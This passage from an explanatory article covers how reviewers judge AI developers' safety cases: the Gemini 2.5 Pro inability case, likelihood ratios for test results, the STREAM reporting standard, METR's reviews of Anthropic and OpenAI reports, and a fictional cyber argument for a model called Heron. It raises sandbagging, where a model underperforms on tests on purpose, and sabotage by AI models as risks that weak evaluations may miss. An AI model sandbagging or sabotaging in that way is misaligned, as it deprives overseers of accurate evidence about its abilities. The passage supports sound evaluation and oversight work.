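Two industrial accidents cast doubt on this. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was trying to hide either fault. If honest mistakes can get past ordinary controls, sabotage that looks like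 a mistake might get past them too.

Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike accident counts as severe by their definition. One counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such an accident on purpose. DeepMind would still have to show either that the model lacks the modest skill required or that DeepMind's controls would catch a bad update. The second would be a control argument, and the reviewers had noticed that DeepMind's reliance on oversight already made it unclear which kind of argument it was making.

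An author can do the same search before submitting a case. For a claim about biological or cyber misuse, this means looking for past attackers who succeeded without the skill that the proxy tasks measure.

### Weighing the evidence

To judge how much a test result supports the claim, a reviewer can compare two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the model lacks the ability / chance of the result if the model has it

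Suppose a model without the ability would fail every task 98% of the time, and a capable model would do so 40% of the time because the testers used a weak scaffold. If the tested model fails every task, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.40, or 2.45, and a reviewer who began with even odds should be about 71% confident that it lacks the ability. If better elicitation cut a capable model's chance of failing every task to 5%, the ratio would be 19.6, and the reviewer should be about 95% confident.

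Two independent tests, each with a ratio of 2.45, would justify about 86% confidence. But if both used the same weak scaffold, a capable model that failed the first would probably fail the second too, so the second would add very little.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case used verbal grades instead of publishing ratios, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks because it lacked the abilities those tasks measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

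The two people who did this step found it the least useful. They thought it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the resulting grades were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. Even a rough estimate can show what to work on first. If most of the doubt comes from the 40% in the example, the developer should improve the scaffold before adding more tasks.

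### Writing the case against

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer's conclusion is unjustified. In one, they criticised the tests, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. In another, they argued that human oversight of employees is a poor guide to oversight of an AI, which can act faster and produce more than people can check. In the third, they objected that DeepMind relied on testing the product without also assuring the quality of its processes and organisation.

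A developer can answer a list of separate doubts one at a time and ignore how they combine. A counter-case makes the developer address the combination. It also helps reviewers avoid looking only for evidence that the system is safe, because they start by trying to show that it isn't.

The reviewers still praised DeepMind for making a clear inability claim, presenting its argument well and publishing thoughtful evaluations. They found DeepMind unusually open about possible defeaters of its case. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field, and warned that harsh public criticism could discourage other companies from publishing their cases.

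### What readers can check in a published report

Most outsiders see only a company's model report, or system card. STREAM is a standard for how these reports should describe automated tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test and its scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

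When details could help an attacker, STREAM lets the developer give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides disclosure into public, trusted-network, and private levels, and generally puts fully specified threat models in the trusted-network level. The public may therefore be unable to check whether the test tasks match the threat, which is one of the most important things to check.

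*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

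Seven of the criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the reports gave example test questions, fully described its elicitation, or specified a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Without such a result, a reader can't tell whether any score would have changed the developer's mind.

These reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies hadn't agreed to follow it. All three scorers had also helped write the standard. Two people usually assessed each test separately, and the scorers sent their judgements to the companies for comment, which reduced the risk of unfair scoring.

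A result can be misleading if the reader doesn't know details such as the question format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later used a harder format that required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer relying on the first comparison could easily be misled into arguing that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

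Reed and colleagues also added human scores to the Gemini 2.5 Pro results, which Google DeepMind had compared only with earlier Gemini models. The model beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, but for one of these the experts had taken a harder version than the model did.

STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not whether the tests are any good, so a company could get full marks for carefully describing an irrelevant test. Stein-Perlman (2025) objected more broadly, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated that a model was safe. In a comment below the post, he said he didn't know why this mattered and that "maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter."

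That doubt is about how much such tests influence what companies do, so it doesn't weaken the objection. If a company cites a test as its reason for leaving out safeguards, the reader needs to know how the score supports the company's conclusion.

### What METR found with more access

Reviewers can check much more when a developer shares unpublished evidence. METR reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR saw unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

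A third review examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The model had saturated most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

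METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this survey. One is that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

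Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, and later wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up questions can bias a survey if they go only to people who gave worrying answers. Anthropic could have reduced the bias by also following up with some people who gave reassuring answers.

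METR also objected to two of the premises. Anthropic assumed without argument that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other sciences, and it considered only full automation. Research could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Evidence from public use can support a later judgement about the model, but it couldn't have justified the release. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

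METR rates separately whether the evidence is clear, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees with the claim. Other reviewers should also separate these judgements, because a developer that reaches the right answer by poor reasoning may get the next one wrong.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing the review. Anthropic requested no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive information, but not to give it a general veto over publication.

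OpenAI had similar control when METR reviewed its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss. It limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, so METR assessed the method and not the decision to publish the weights. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Before publication, OpenAI had METR remove a comparison with an earlier draft, which it considered confidential, but METR's conclusions stayed the same.

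The most important unresolved recommendation was METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other information. It later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. A holistic judgement may be sensible when every test has faults, but a reviewer who can't see the thresholds can't confirm that the model fell below them or that the company chose them before seeing the results.

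Readers should ask who could edit or block a review, who paid for it, and what the reviewers could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. The right to request an outside review also helps little if nobody uses it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

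### The safety engineers' objection

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In their March 2026 critique, Feakins and two co-authors object that developers test a finished model, find no problem and conclude that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence for its safety.

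The critics warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a document serves only to approve a decision the company has already made. They also find a gap in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks without explaining why that evidence is sufficient.

The template does include monitoring after release, and the critics acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a model's lifecycle. An inability claim is also about what the finished model can do, so establishing it requires testing that model. But records from development would make the tests more convincing. For example, a reviewer could check what dangerous material the developer had filtered from the training data, or whether the model's scores had suddenly dropped in a way that suggests sandbagging.

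The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and co-authors reply that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development onwards.

They also criticise Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the counter-cases in the DeepMind review, because the reviewers took that method from existing safety-engineering guidance and used it to test a safety case rather than replace it.

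### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following the Code isn't conclusive proof. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Companies that sign it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points, which can be based on time, training compute, new tools or the compute available when people use the model. They have to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. A new scaffold could undermine an inability claim well within a year, so the lighter tests matter more than the annual review for catching one.

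The Code often requires at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones, so the developer of a very weak model should not need elaborate tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation methods that are state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do.

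Signatories also need qualified, independent evaluators from outside the company. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions: the company has already proven the model comparably safe, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A reviewer should look closely at any use of the first exemption, because it has the same weaknesses as any argument that relies on an earlier model.

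California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use of their models. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine can't be used to enforce an outside audit or a particular standard of elicitation that the company's framework never mentions.

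### Repairing a faulty argument

Suppose a fictional company makes this argument for its model, Heron:

1. Heron cannot meaningfully help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack.
2. Every serious cyberattack requires the attacker to discover an unknown software flaw.
3. We gave Heron 300 varied tasks that involved discovering such flaws, and it solved none.
4. We tested the version that customers will use, in an ordinary chat window.
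5. Our product team reviewed the results and approved the conclusion.
6. Heron therefore needs no cyber safeguards for as long as we offer it.

The third sentence may be accurate, but each of the others has a fault. The first doesn't specify the attacker, the harm, the baseline or how much help counts. The second has an obvious counter-example, since attackers often use published flaws that their victims haven't fixed. The fourth makes the failures weak evidence, because a capable model might also fail if it refused or had no tools. In the fifth, the people who approve the argument benefit from the release. The sixth has no expiry date and doesn't account for later scaffolds.

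The company could repair the argument as follows, provided that new tests gave these results:

1. Until 31 March, Heron does not make a person with a computing degree, one month and $10,000 more than twice as likely to break into a small company's network through a software flaw, compared with the tools of 2023.
2. Such a break-in requires exploiting at least one flaw, whether published or newly discovered.
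3. A helpful-only version of Heron, with hacking tools and fine-tuning on solved examples, exploited none of 300 published flaws in undefended practice systems.
4. In a randomised trial in which such people attacked a practice network, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio ended at 1.6.
5. Outside reviewers, whose report we could not block, read the transcripts and found no failures that an easy fix would have removed.
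6. Heron therefore needs no safeguards against this kind of break-in before 31 March, and we will retest it sooner if anyone publishes a clearly better scaffold.

If the helpful-only version of Heron had exploited 40 of the 300 flaws, rewording the argument couldn't have fixed it, and the company would have had to consider safeguards. The reviewer can still include an objection to the repaired argument in a counter-case: attackers can also get into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password, and the company has made no claim about whether Heron can help with that.
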